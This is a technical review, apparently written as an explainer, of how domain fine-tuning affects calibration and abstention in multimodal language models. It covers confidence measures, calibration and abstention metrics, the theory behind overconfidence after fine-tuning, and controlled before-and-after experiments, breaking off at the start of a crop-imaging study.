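# Calibration and Abstention Failures in Domain-Fine-Tuned Multimodal Language Models

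## Fine-tuned models, confidence and abstention: terms and measures

A vision-language model, also called a multimodal language model, is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Given a chest X-ray and the question "Is there fluid around the lungs?", it may return a word, a letter from a list of options or a paragraph. General models learn from very broad collections of images and text. Hospitals, surveyors and manufacturers often need a model for only one kind of image, so they fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on examples from their own field. The result is called a specialist model.

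Fine-tuning is meant to make more of a model's answers right, but calibration and abstention also matter to anyone who acts on those answers. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A model abstains when it declines to give a substantive answer because it cannot answer the question reliably. Fine-tuning can make both calibration and abstention worse while raising accuracy, and an accuracy score will not show that they got worse.

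### From an image and a question to probabilities

Many vision-language models consist of a visual encoder joined to an existing language model. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) tested three such models, Qwen2.5-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and LLaVA-v1.5, in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*. In the usual design, the encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A small connecting network maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for tokens, which are words and word fragments. The language model then processes the image vectors and the question as one sequence.

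For the next position in that sequence the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks tokens. At 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The software generates "I cannot tell from this image" as a string of tokens like any other answer, with no special output reserved for it, and the probability of that string depends on training.

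Supervised fine-tuning changes these probabilities directly. The developer supplies images, questions and desired answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the desired answers more probable. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added as a correction, $W' = W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA restricts how far and in what directions the weights can change, but its training target is the same as in full fine-tuning. Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning has a different target, which is to make highly graded answers more probable. The model generates its own answers, and a scoring rule or a second model grades them, so the result depends heavily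 on the grading. For example, a rule that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else gives "I cannot tell" the same score as an error.

Developers specialise models mostly for practical reasons. Computed tomography scans and pathology slides are rare in the training data of general models, as is the vocabulary of the accompanying reports. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight general models with between 2 and 38 billion parameters on a pool of three medical question sets. Accuracies ranged from 43% to 65%, and mean confidence exceeded accuracy in every case. A hospital may also want answers in a fixed format, or a model small enough to run on its own machines so that patient data stay on site.

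### Wrong answers, confident wrong answers and missing abstentions

People often run three failures together under the word "hallucination", and they need different remedies.

A model that places a right-lung nodule in the left lung has given a wrong answer. Accuracy measures errors of this sort, and more or better training data may reduce them.

A model can also fail by reporting confidence that doesn't match its accuracy. A clinician is more likely to recheck the same misplaced nodule if the model reports 55% confidence than if it reports 95%. Byun and colleagues give the example of a clinician who skips laboratory tests because a model attached 90% confidence to an incorrect diagnosis. A model that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, despite its mediocre accuracy.

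A model fails to abstain when it answers a question that has no good answer, such as a question about the kidneys when the image shows only the chest. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) count a question as answerable if the evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer, and as unanswerable if nobody could reliably determine one, which includes cases where several rival answers are equally defensible. They made answerable questions unanswerable by masking or cropping the decisive part of an image, blurring it, adding contradictory information, or rewriting the question to ask for something the image does not contain. Extra medical knowledge does not help a model on unanswerable questions, because every substantive answer is a mistake.

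Abstention in this sense differs from refusal on safety grounds. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on text models, sorts the reasons for declining into problems with the query, limits of the model's knowledge, and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates all three with short text prompts. One asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out without specifying which version, another asks who wrote a novel that does not exist, and a third asks for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. The lock request has a correct answer, which the model may well be able to give. Refusing it is a response to possible harm and does not indicate how reliable the answer would have been, so calibration has no bearing on the refusal.

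Safety refusals and abstentions can be hard to tell apart when scoring replies. Replying "I can't give medical advice" to a legible X-ray is a safety refusal, but a search for set phrases may count it as an abstention. Madhusudhan and colleagues detect abstention with such a search, while Itai and colleagues use a second language model to judge each reply. Sometimes a model declines and then answers anyway ("I can't say, but it might be a fracture"). Wen and colleagues call these replies partial abstentions, and researchers have to decide how to count them.

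The wording of the prompt matters even more. *From Knowing to Abstaining* is one of several works to raise this:

 the 2026 paper objects that many benchmarks offer an explicit "unanswerable" option, and so measure a prompted judgement rather than whether a model abstains of its own accord. (Multiple-choice tests with a "none of the above" option share this feature.) The difference can be very large. On exam questions with images from science, engineering and medicine, Madhusudhan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of unanswerable questions under a standard prompt. A prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers raised the figure to 41.7%, while accuracy on answerable questions hardly moved, from 60.7% to 59.7%. GPT-5 went from 4.9% to 37.2% and lost more accuracy, from 68.3% to 61.8%. An abstention rate therefore describes a model together with a prompt,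 and a comparison before and after fine-tuning means little unless the prompt stays fixed.

### Where a confidence score comes from

Researchers obtain confidence from token probabilities, from agreement among repeated answers, or by asking the model for a number.

Token probability is the confidence measure that takes the least computation. For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the chosen letter. For a free-text question, it is a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Ding and colleagues use perplexity, which is low when the tokens were on average probable. However, the score depends on the answer's wording. "Cardiomegaly", "enlarged heart" and "the heart is enlarged" divide the probability among them, so each may have a low probability even when the model's outputs all describe the same finding. Some commercial services also withhold these probabilities.

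Even where the wording causes no trouble, token probability can become less useful for identifying wrong answers when the questions are unfamiliar. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, tested BLIP, a small and now old vision-language model fine-tuned on questions about everyday photographs. On similar questions, almost no errors remained after they dropped the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence. On questions that needed outside knowledge or were written to trip models up, about 40% of the remaining answers were wrong even after they dropped the least confident half.

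Agreement over repeated samples avoids the wording problem. The researcher asks the same question many times at a temperature above 0, groups answers that mean the same, and uses the share that agree as the confidence. Byun and colleagues draw 20 answers per question. Ding and colleagues generate one reference answer at temperature 0, draw ten more at temperature 1, and use a small language model to judge which of them match it. This takes ten or twenty runs per question, and the matching can introduce mistakes. A more serious problem is that the method misses errors the model makes consistently. If fine-tuning has led a model to associate a certain shadow with a tumour, it may wrongly answer "tumour" all twenty times, giving a confidence of 1.

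A partial solution is to vary the wording of the question instead of the random draw. Khan and Fu generated rewordings of each question and counted how often BLIP's answer stayed the same. Some high-confidence wrong answers changed under rewording and some low-confidence right answers did not, so ranking the questions by consistency gave a different order from ranking them by confidence.

Stated confidence needs only one run and works with any service, but the number may reflect habits of phrasing as much as any estimate of correctness. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models text-only questions and had them state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

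The timing of the confidence request also matters. Ding and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on questions that require outside knowledge and several steps of reasoning. When they asked for the answer and confidence together, the model was confident but wrong on 13.5% of the questions. When they asked for confidence in a second turn, after the answer, the share rose to 67.1%. They suggest that the model's own first answer may act as a misleading sign of correctness.

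Across their tests, token probability matched correctness better than stated confidence did, and agreement often did better still. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers used separate data to tune a cut-off for token probability and agreement, but not for ordinary stated confidence. The ranking also varied. On the knowledge-heavy questions, agreement correctly classified only 54% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers as right or wrong, against 76% for confidence stated along with the answer. So if one study reads a specialist model's confidence from token probabilities and another asks a general model to state its confidence, the difference between their results could come entirely from the method.

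### Measures of calibration and ranking

Suppose a model gives $N$ answers. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of answer $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that among all answers with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right, for every value of $p$:

$$P(a = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

Few answers in a test set share exactly the same confidence, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin and averages the differences, weighted by the number of answers. In the notation of Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, it is

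$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. The bins usually have equal width, so that with ten bins one covers 0 to 0.1, the next 0.1 to 0.2, and so on.

Nixon and colleagues proposed adaptive calibration error (ACE), which sets the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. Their version also averages over the $K$ classes among which an image classifier chooses:

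$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(r,k) - \mathrm{conf}(r,k)\bigr|$$

Free-text answers have no fixed list of classes. When each answer has one confidence, there is no average over classes, and the measure is the mean of the differences over $R$ bins with equal numbers of answers.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

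$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - a_i)^2$$

Lower is better for all three measures. The Brier score combines calibration error with other components, so it can fall without any improvement in calibration if a model becomes more accurate or better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, in *Scene graph-guided uncertainty decomposition improves confidence calibration in surgical visual question answering*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a better Brier score for their system than for its rivals, but describe its calibration only as "competitive", with an ECE of 17%. Their system uses graph networks and is not a fine-tuned vision-language model.

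Discrimination is the ability of confidence to rank right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_R N_W} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in W} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \right)$$

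Here $R$ and $W$ are the sets of right and wrong answers, and $N_R$ and $N_W$ are their sizes. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving every score can ruin calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged.

### Why the bins matter when confidence sits near 1

With ten equal-width bins, every answer between 0.9 and 1 lands in the same bin. Overconfidence and underconfidence inside that bin can then cancel. Imagine 50 answers at confidence 0.92, all of them right, and 50 at 0.98, of which 45 are right. The bin has a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 95%, so ECE is 0. Split the same range at 0.95 and each half shows an error of 0.08, so ECE is 0.08. No answer has changed. (Confidence in this example even ranks the answers the wrong way round, with an AUROC of about 0.24, and the ten-bin ECE gives no hint of it.)

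The choice of bins also affects ECE for real models. Dai and Wang scored the same GPT-5.2 answers to general-knowledge questions in several ways. ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten equally filled bins. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the figures were 0.115, 0.145 and 0.078. Most of the confidence levels both models reported were one of a few round numbers, so a small shift in a bin edge moved many answers into a different bin.

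Changing the number of bins does not remove the difficulty. According to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), few bins give a stable but biased estimate, while many bins leave some with so few answers that chance dominates them. In simulations based on image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found consistently less bias with equally filled bins than with equal-width bins, and Byun and colleagues use ACE as their main measure for this reason. Equally filled bins do not fully solve the problem for stated confidence, however. If two thirds of the answers have a confidence of exactly 100, most of the bins contain only those answers, and the sorting order alone determines which of them go into which bin.

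How much the choice of bins matters depends on the size of the effect. With any bins, ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy over all answers, and it equals that gap when every bin errs in the same direction. For Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the general models in the medical tests, Byun and colleagues report a gap of 0.338, an ECE of 0.340 and an ACE of 0.338. Overconfidence that large shows up under any binning. A difference in ECE of 0.02 or 0.03 between two models is weak evidence unless it holds under several choices of bins.

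### Measures of abstention

Once a model may abstain, each question has one of five outcomes. Wen and colleagues number them as follows.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_3$ |
| Unanswerable question | none possible | $N_4$ | $N_5$ |

With $N$ now standing for all questions, the four main rates are

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{N_1 + N_2 + N_4}{N} \qquad \text{Selective accuracy} = \frac{N_1}{N_1 + N_2 + N_4}$$

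$$\text{Correct-abstention rate} = \frac{N_5}{N_4 + N_5} \qquad \text{Wrongful-abstention rate} = \frac{N_3}{N_1 + N_2 + N_3}$$

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. The correct-abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines to answer, and the wrongful-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that it declines to answer.

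Papers also use the name "abstention recall", but its meaning varies. Wen and colleagues add $N_2$ to the denominator because they reason that a model should have abstained wherever it answered wrongly, so their recall can be well below the correct-abstention rate for the same replies. Strictly, an abstention is wrongful only if the model could have given the correct answer. The wrongful-abstention rate therefore overstates the harm, because it counts every abstention on an answerable question, including those where the model would have been wrong.

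A model's correct-abstention rate (the share of unanswerable questions it declines to answer) and its wrongful-abstention rate (the share of answerable ones it declines) are of little use separately. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested four vision-language models on images with both kinds of question. LLaVA had the highest correct-abstention rate, 96.7%, but it also abstained on 97.2% of the answerable questions, although the prompt told it to mark questions as unanswerable only where appropriate. Gemini Flash had the lowest correct-abstention rate, 60%, but its wrongful-abstention rate was 15%, so it was far better than LLaVA at telling the two kinds of question apart.

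Abstention can also come from outside the model's text. In selective question answering, the system answers only if confidence is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and raises selective accuracy only to the extent that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Reports of calibration error then need to specify which answers they include. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) computes the error only on examples where the system does not abstain, so a model could look better calibrated simply because a filter removed its worst cases.

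Accuracy can improve while abstention gets worse, or the reverse, even without fine-tuning on a specialized field. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which used text-only questions, found that interventions to improve reasoning raised accuracy but worsened abstention. Madhusudhan and colleagues found the opposite when they placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a pipeline where a second agent checked each answer and could replace it with "I don't know". The correct-abstention rate on the exam questions rose from 1.2% to 82.9%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 38.2%.

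### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A hospital tests a model on 100 answerable questions about its own scans, fine-tunes the model, and repeats the test.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 34 |
| Abstentions | 20 | 2 |
| Coverage | 80% | 98% |
| Selective accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Wrongful-abstention rate | 20% | 2% |
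| Mean confidence of answers | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Confidence minus selective accuracy | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Fine-tuning raises accuracy over all 100 questions from 56% to 64% and improves the wrongful-abstention rate, but the model also gives ten more wrong answers. If its earlier answers all stay the same, it gets only 8 of the 18 newly answered questions (44%) right. Its mean confidence over all answers rises to 0.93. ECE is at least 0.05 before tuning and at least 0.28 after it, regardless of how the answers are binned.

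If every answer had the mean confidence, the Brier score would worsen from 0.21 to 0.30. This is a rough estimate, because the table does not include enough information to calculate the actual score.

AUROC could rise or fall after tuning. Suppose all 64 right answers have a confidence of 0.95 and all 34 wrong ones about 0.89, which keeps the mean at 0.93. AUROC is then 1, a perfect ranking, and a threshold of 0.9 would remove every error. Calibration is still very poor, because answers at 0.89 are never right. If every answer instead had a confidence of 0.93, AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones.

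The table omits the correct-abstention rate because the test contains no unanswerable questions. The drop from 20 abstentions to 2 suggests that the tuned model might also answer questions it should decline, but checking this would require a second test that includes such questions.

Whether the hospital should prefer the tuned model depends on how much harm an error does. Give each right answer 1 point, each abstention 0, and each wrong answer a penalty of $w$ points. The original model scores $56 - 24w$ and the tuned one $64 - 34w$, so they tie at $w = 0.8$. If errors do little harm because a radiologist checks every answer, the tuned model is the better choice. At $w = 1$ the original model leads by 32 points to 30. At $w = 5$ the scores are −64 and −106, and the hospital would do better not to use either model without filtering its answers.

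## Theory: how training on answered questions can raise confidence

Overconfidence after fine-tuning needs an explanation, because the usual training loss penalises it. For each token of a desired answer, supervised fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token $y$. Suppose that a share $q$ of all scans with a certain appearance show fluid around the lungs, and that the model gives "yes" the probability $p$ for each of them. The expected loss is

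$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. If $q = 0.7$, the expected loss is 0.61 at a probability of 0.7 and 0.93 at a probability of 0.95. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the general result: expected cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the model reproduces the true probabilities of the answers. With unlimited, representative training data, the optimum is therefore a calibrated model.

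### What the guarantee requires

A model can be calibrated without reaching that optimum. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show that for yes/no outcomes a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment to its output probabilities would lower its expected loss. For example, if answers given a probability of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the loss. They suggest, but do not prove, that deep networks are flexible enough to learn such adjustments during training.

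Simpler models may not be calibrated. In one counterexample, negative cases are spread evenly over the values from −3 to 1 and positive cases from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the two are equally common, so the correct probability there is 0.5. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, which rises through that range and is wrong almost everywhere in it.

Large language models seem to start out calibrated. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining on cross-entropy should keep one kind of calibration error small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss. They reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

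However, the guarantee concerns the expected loss over all questions of a certain kind, whereas a developer minimises the loss on a finite training set. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) names overfitting and model mismatch as reasons why a proper loss can still give poor calibration. The guarantee also assumes that users ask the same kinds of question as the training set contains, and that the developer optimises cross-entropy. It covers only token probabilities, so cross-entropy makes a stated confidence such as "I am 95% sure" accurate only if the desired answers include suitable examples.

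### Overfitting after the training answers are right

Take a question with two options, and let $m$ be the margin between their scores $z$, which are also known as logits. The softmax formula reduces to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

for the option with the higher logit. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a margin of 5 gives 0.993. The answer is the same in both cases, but the loss on a correctly answered training question drops from 0.127 to 0.007. However large the margin, a larger one lowers the loss a little further. Once a model answers every training question correctly, making it more confident is the main way left to reduce the training loss.

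New questions show the cost. Suppose the model gets 80% of them right and has the same margin on every answer:

| Logit margin | Confidence | Loss on training questions (100% right) | Loss on new questions (80% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.01 |

The best margin for the new questions would be about 1.4, which gives a confidence of 0.8. Training does not settle on this margin because the training set contains no mistakes that would increase the loss when confidence is high.

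Guo and colleagues observed this pattern in a 110-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its cross-entropy on test images got worse while its test error improved from 29% to 27%. A developer who kept the most accurate version would have kept one with worse probabilities. They also found that increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. This fits the explanation, since smaller weights tend to produce smaller margins, but Guo and colleagues did not claim to have established causes.

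The evidence from fine-tuned language models is less consistent. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small text-only model, on classification tasks. They showed that cross-entropy tends to enlarge the final layer's weights, and found this growth under both full fine-tuning and LoRA. On RTE, a task of judging whether one text implies another, the size of those weights rose from 0.78 to 1.21 under LoRA but barely changed under full fine-tuning. Yet full fine-tuning gave the larger ECE, 21% against 12%. Growth in the final layer therefore cannot fully explain the miscalibration. Logits also depend on the features that the layer receives, and full fine-tuning can enlarge the margins by changing those features.

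How much overfitting to expect depends on the data. Błasiok and colleagues point out that older image classifiers fitted small datasets exactly, whereas newer models train on so much data that their training and test losses are nearly equal. Fine-tuning with several passes over a specialist dataset resembles the older case, even if the model is new.

### Abstentions that never appear as targets

A typical specialist dataset contains only answered questions, and that affects abstention even without any overfitting. Let $c$ be the correct next token, and let $y_k$ be 1 if $k = c$ and 0 for every other token. The loss is

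$$L = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The derivative of $-z_c$ with respect to $z_k$ is $-y_k$. The derivative of the logarithm is $e^{z_k}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is just $p_k$. Hence

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

Gradient descent changes each logit in proportion to $y_k - p_k$. It raises the correct token's logit in proportion to $1 - p_c$ and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. If a token that begins an abstention is never the target at that position, every training step lowers its logit.

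For example, suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "cannot" 0.1, and the target is "yes". If we assume for simplicity that training updates the logits directly, a step size of 1 changes them by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. The probability of "cannot" falls from 10% to 7.5%. If the target for a similar question is then "no", the logit of "cannot" falls again, but its probability rises to 8.3% because the logit of "yes" falls much further. The logit of "cannot" therefore falls at every step, even though its probability can briefly rise when the model was confidently wrong.

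The push also weakens as the probability of abstaining falls, from 0.1 at a probability of 0.1 to 0.001 at a probability of 0.001. Frequent abstention should therefore decline quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

In a real model the logits share weights, so a training step on one question changes the answers to others. In Tomihari and Sato's approximation, the effect of each training example on a new input is partly proportional to how similar the two inputs' features are. Training on hundreds of answered questions about chest X-rays would then also make the model less likely to abstain when a chest X-ray doesn't show enough to answer the question. Their approximation assumes one pass of small steps on a classifier, so it is only a rough guide to a vision-language model that writes free text.

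None of this conflicts with the proper-scoring argument. If every question in the training population has an answer, a perfectly calibrated model would assign abstention a probability of zero. Problems arise when users ask kinds of questions that the training set left out.

The argument is weaker for a "none of the above" (NOTA) option in a multiple-choice test, because the model answers with a letter, such as D, that is also the correct answer to many other questions. If the right answers are spread evenly over four letters and the model gives D a probability of 0.25, three quarters of the questions push D down by 0.25 and one quarter push it up by 0.75, so the pushes cancel. Training can still teach the model to avoid D when it is labelled "none of the above", but only if the training set includes such options and they are rarely or never correct. If the set has no NOTA options, fine-tuning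 puts no direct pressure on them, and any change in how often the model picks them must have another cause.

### Scoring that rewards guesses

If a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

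They propose to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold given in the instructions. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. Take $t = 0.75$, so that an error costs 3 points. (Their text prints 2 for this case, but the formula gives 3.) A model with a 0.6 chance of being right expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points from answering and should abstain. Without the penalty it would expect +0.6 and should answer. The tie in the earlier hospital example follows from the same rule: a penalty of 0.8 corresponds to a threshold of 0.44, which was the tuned model's accuracy on its newly answered questions.

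Supervised fine-tuning does not use such scores directly, as its loss is cross-entropy. They come in when a developer compares several tuned versions and keeps the most accurate. In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning they can replace cross-entropy altogether, and then they can raise confidence as well as discourage abstention. Return to the scans of which 70% show fluid. If the model draws "yes" with probability $p$ and earns 1 point when right, its expected reward is

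$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

The best choice is $p = 1$. The model's confidence would then be 1, but its answers would be right 70% of the time, and repeated sampling would give the same answer every time. Unlike cross-entropy, a right-or-wrong reward is not a proper scoring rule.

GPT-4's calibration worsened after reinforcement learning, which is often cited here but is weak evidence for this cause in particular. OpenAI trained the model with human feedback, and people may prefer confident prose for many reasons. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) claim more broadly that training pipelines degrade calibration because nobody measures it. They looked at public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none. This supports their point about what developers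 measure, but it does not show how much a developer's choice of test changes a model. Their position paper includes no new experiments.

### Unfamiliar images and distorted features

A model can be perfectly calibrated at the hospital that supplied its training data and overconfident at another. Suppose a certain shadow means fluid in 95% of cases at the first hospital but only 70% at the second, where a different disease is common. A model that has learned the 95% figure is overconfident by 25 percentage points at the second hospital. This can happen without overfitting, even when the training loss is as low as possible.

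Fine-tuning can add to the problem by damaging what the model had learned about other images. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a two-layer linear model, $f(x) = v^\top B x$. The matrix $B$ turns the input into features, and the final layer $v$ turns the features into an answer. Gradients change $B$ only in directions that occur in the training inputs. The final layer adapts to the changed features, but it is also applied to inputs whose features never changed.

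A two-dimensional example shows how training both layers can cause errors outside the training data. Suppose the true answer is $x_1 + x_2$, the pretrained features are exactly right at $B = (1, 1)$, $v$ starts at 0, and $x_2$ is always 0 in the training data. Training only $v$ (linear probing) gives $v = 1$ and correct answers everywhere. Training both layers in very small steps gives $v = 0.79$ and $B = (1.27, 1)$. The model's coefficient on $x_1$ is then 1, so it fits the training data perfectly. But its coefficient on $x_2$ is 0.79 instead of 1, so it is wrong when $x_2$ is not 0, even though its pretrained features could handle those inputs.

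Kumar and colleagues tested image classifiers on ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on familiar images and 59% on unfamiliar ones, while linear probing averaged 83% and 66%. Their theory uses squared error and is about accuracy. To explain overconfidence, it needs the further assumption that fine-tuning raises confidence on unfamiliar images too, which is plausible if training has enlarged weights that every input passes through.

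*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration directly. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, which matches images with short descriptions but does not write answers, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They then tested it on ImageNet and on five related sets with unusual images, such as sketches and objects in odd positions.

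| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3% | 81.5% | 0.057 | 0.088 |
| Five unfamiliar sets, mean | 58.4% | 57.5% | 0.074 | 0.219 |

Accuracy on the unfamiliar sets hardly changed, but the calibration error tripled. Calibration can also worsen when accuracy improves. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 71.7% while expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.055 to 0.147.

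It is doubtful that distorted features caused this. Kumar and colleagues recommend training the final layer first and then the whole model, which should limit the distortion. When Oh and colleagues tried this, the mean ECE on the unfamiliar sets fell from 0.219 to 0.147 for one version of CLIP but rose for two others, from 0.280 to 0.327 and from 0.204 to 0.252. The comparison is an imperfect test of the theory, because their ordinary fine-tuning already began with a suitable final layer built from CLIP's text encoder, whereas the theory assumes a random or otherwise unsuitable one. Vision-language models that generate answers also keep a pretrained output layer, so this distortion may be milder in them than in a classifier with a new final layer.

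### Observations that would separate the causes

The four explanations predict different patterns, but most of the differences show up only if a researcher tests the same model at several points in training and on several kinds of question.

| Cause | Distinctive prediction | What should reduce the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Calibration gets worse on new images from the training field with each further pass, after the training answers are already right | Fewer passes, more data, or lowering all confidence by a common factor |
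| Missing abstention targets | Free-text abstentions fall from the first steps, even if confidence on answerable questions stays accurate | Adding unanswerable questions with abstentions as targets |
| Scoring | Runs with the same data and different grading end with different abstention rates | A penalty for wrong answers |
| Shift and distorted features | Calibration stays good on the training field and worsens with distance from it | Data from the new setting or, if distortion is to blame, changing the features less |

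Temperature scaling helps test whether uniformly inflated margins cause miscalibration. It divides all logits by one number, chosen on held-out data, and so shrinks every margin by the same factor. If inflated margins are the cause, this should remove most of the calibration error. For Tomihari and Sato's fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, temperature scaling cut ECE on RTE from 21.2% to 5.1%, and for the LoRA version from 11.9% to 6.2%. The test data came from the same task, so shift cannot explain the calibration error, and this result points to overfitting. For the fine-tuned CLIP model, Oh and colleagues chose the temperature on ImageNet. ECE fell from 0.088 to 0.046 on ImageNet, but only from 0.219 to 0.126 on the unfamiliar sets. Inflated margins could account for the error that temperature scaling removed, but the remaining error needs a cause specific to the unfamiliar images.

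Temperature scaling can also help to identify missing abstention targets. It divides the logits by a positive number, which leaves their order unchanged, so a model that always outputs its most probable token will give the same answers as before, even if its confidence now matches its accuracy. If abstentions are still missing after a good recalibration, overfitted margins did not remove them.

The effect of scoring is harder to isolate. A model that has learned to guess for points might still have usable information about how likely it is to be right. If so, describing a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt should make it abstain again. The large effect of such a prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, fits that account. It would fit a lack of abstention targets in training equally well if fine-tuning had made the model less likely to abstain without removing its ability to do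 so. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing the grading while keeping the training questions and the prompt fixed.

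## Controlled experiments: one model before and after fine-tuning

Two released models usually differ in size, pretraining and instruction tuning as well as in specialist training, so a difference in their calibration has many possible causes. Testing one model before and after fine-tuning, with the same questions and prompt, rules out most of them. Fine-tuning a second copy with one change, such as a different number of unanswerable questions in the training set, then helps show which part of the training affected calibration.

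### Losing and regaining abstention on plant images

*AgroGround* (Alshehhi, Han and Anwer, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on photographs of crops. It uses LoRA to fine-tune the 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model. Each instruction names a target, usually a plant disease, and the model has to draw a box around every instance of it, or return an empty list if there are none. An empty list can be a correct answer ("there is none here") rather than an abstention, but the skill is much the same, because the model has to notice that the question assumes something the image does not show.

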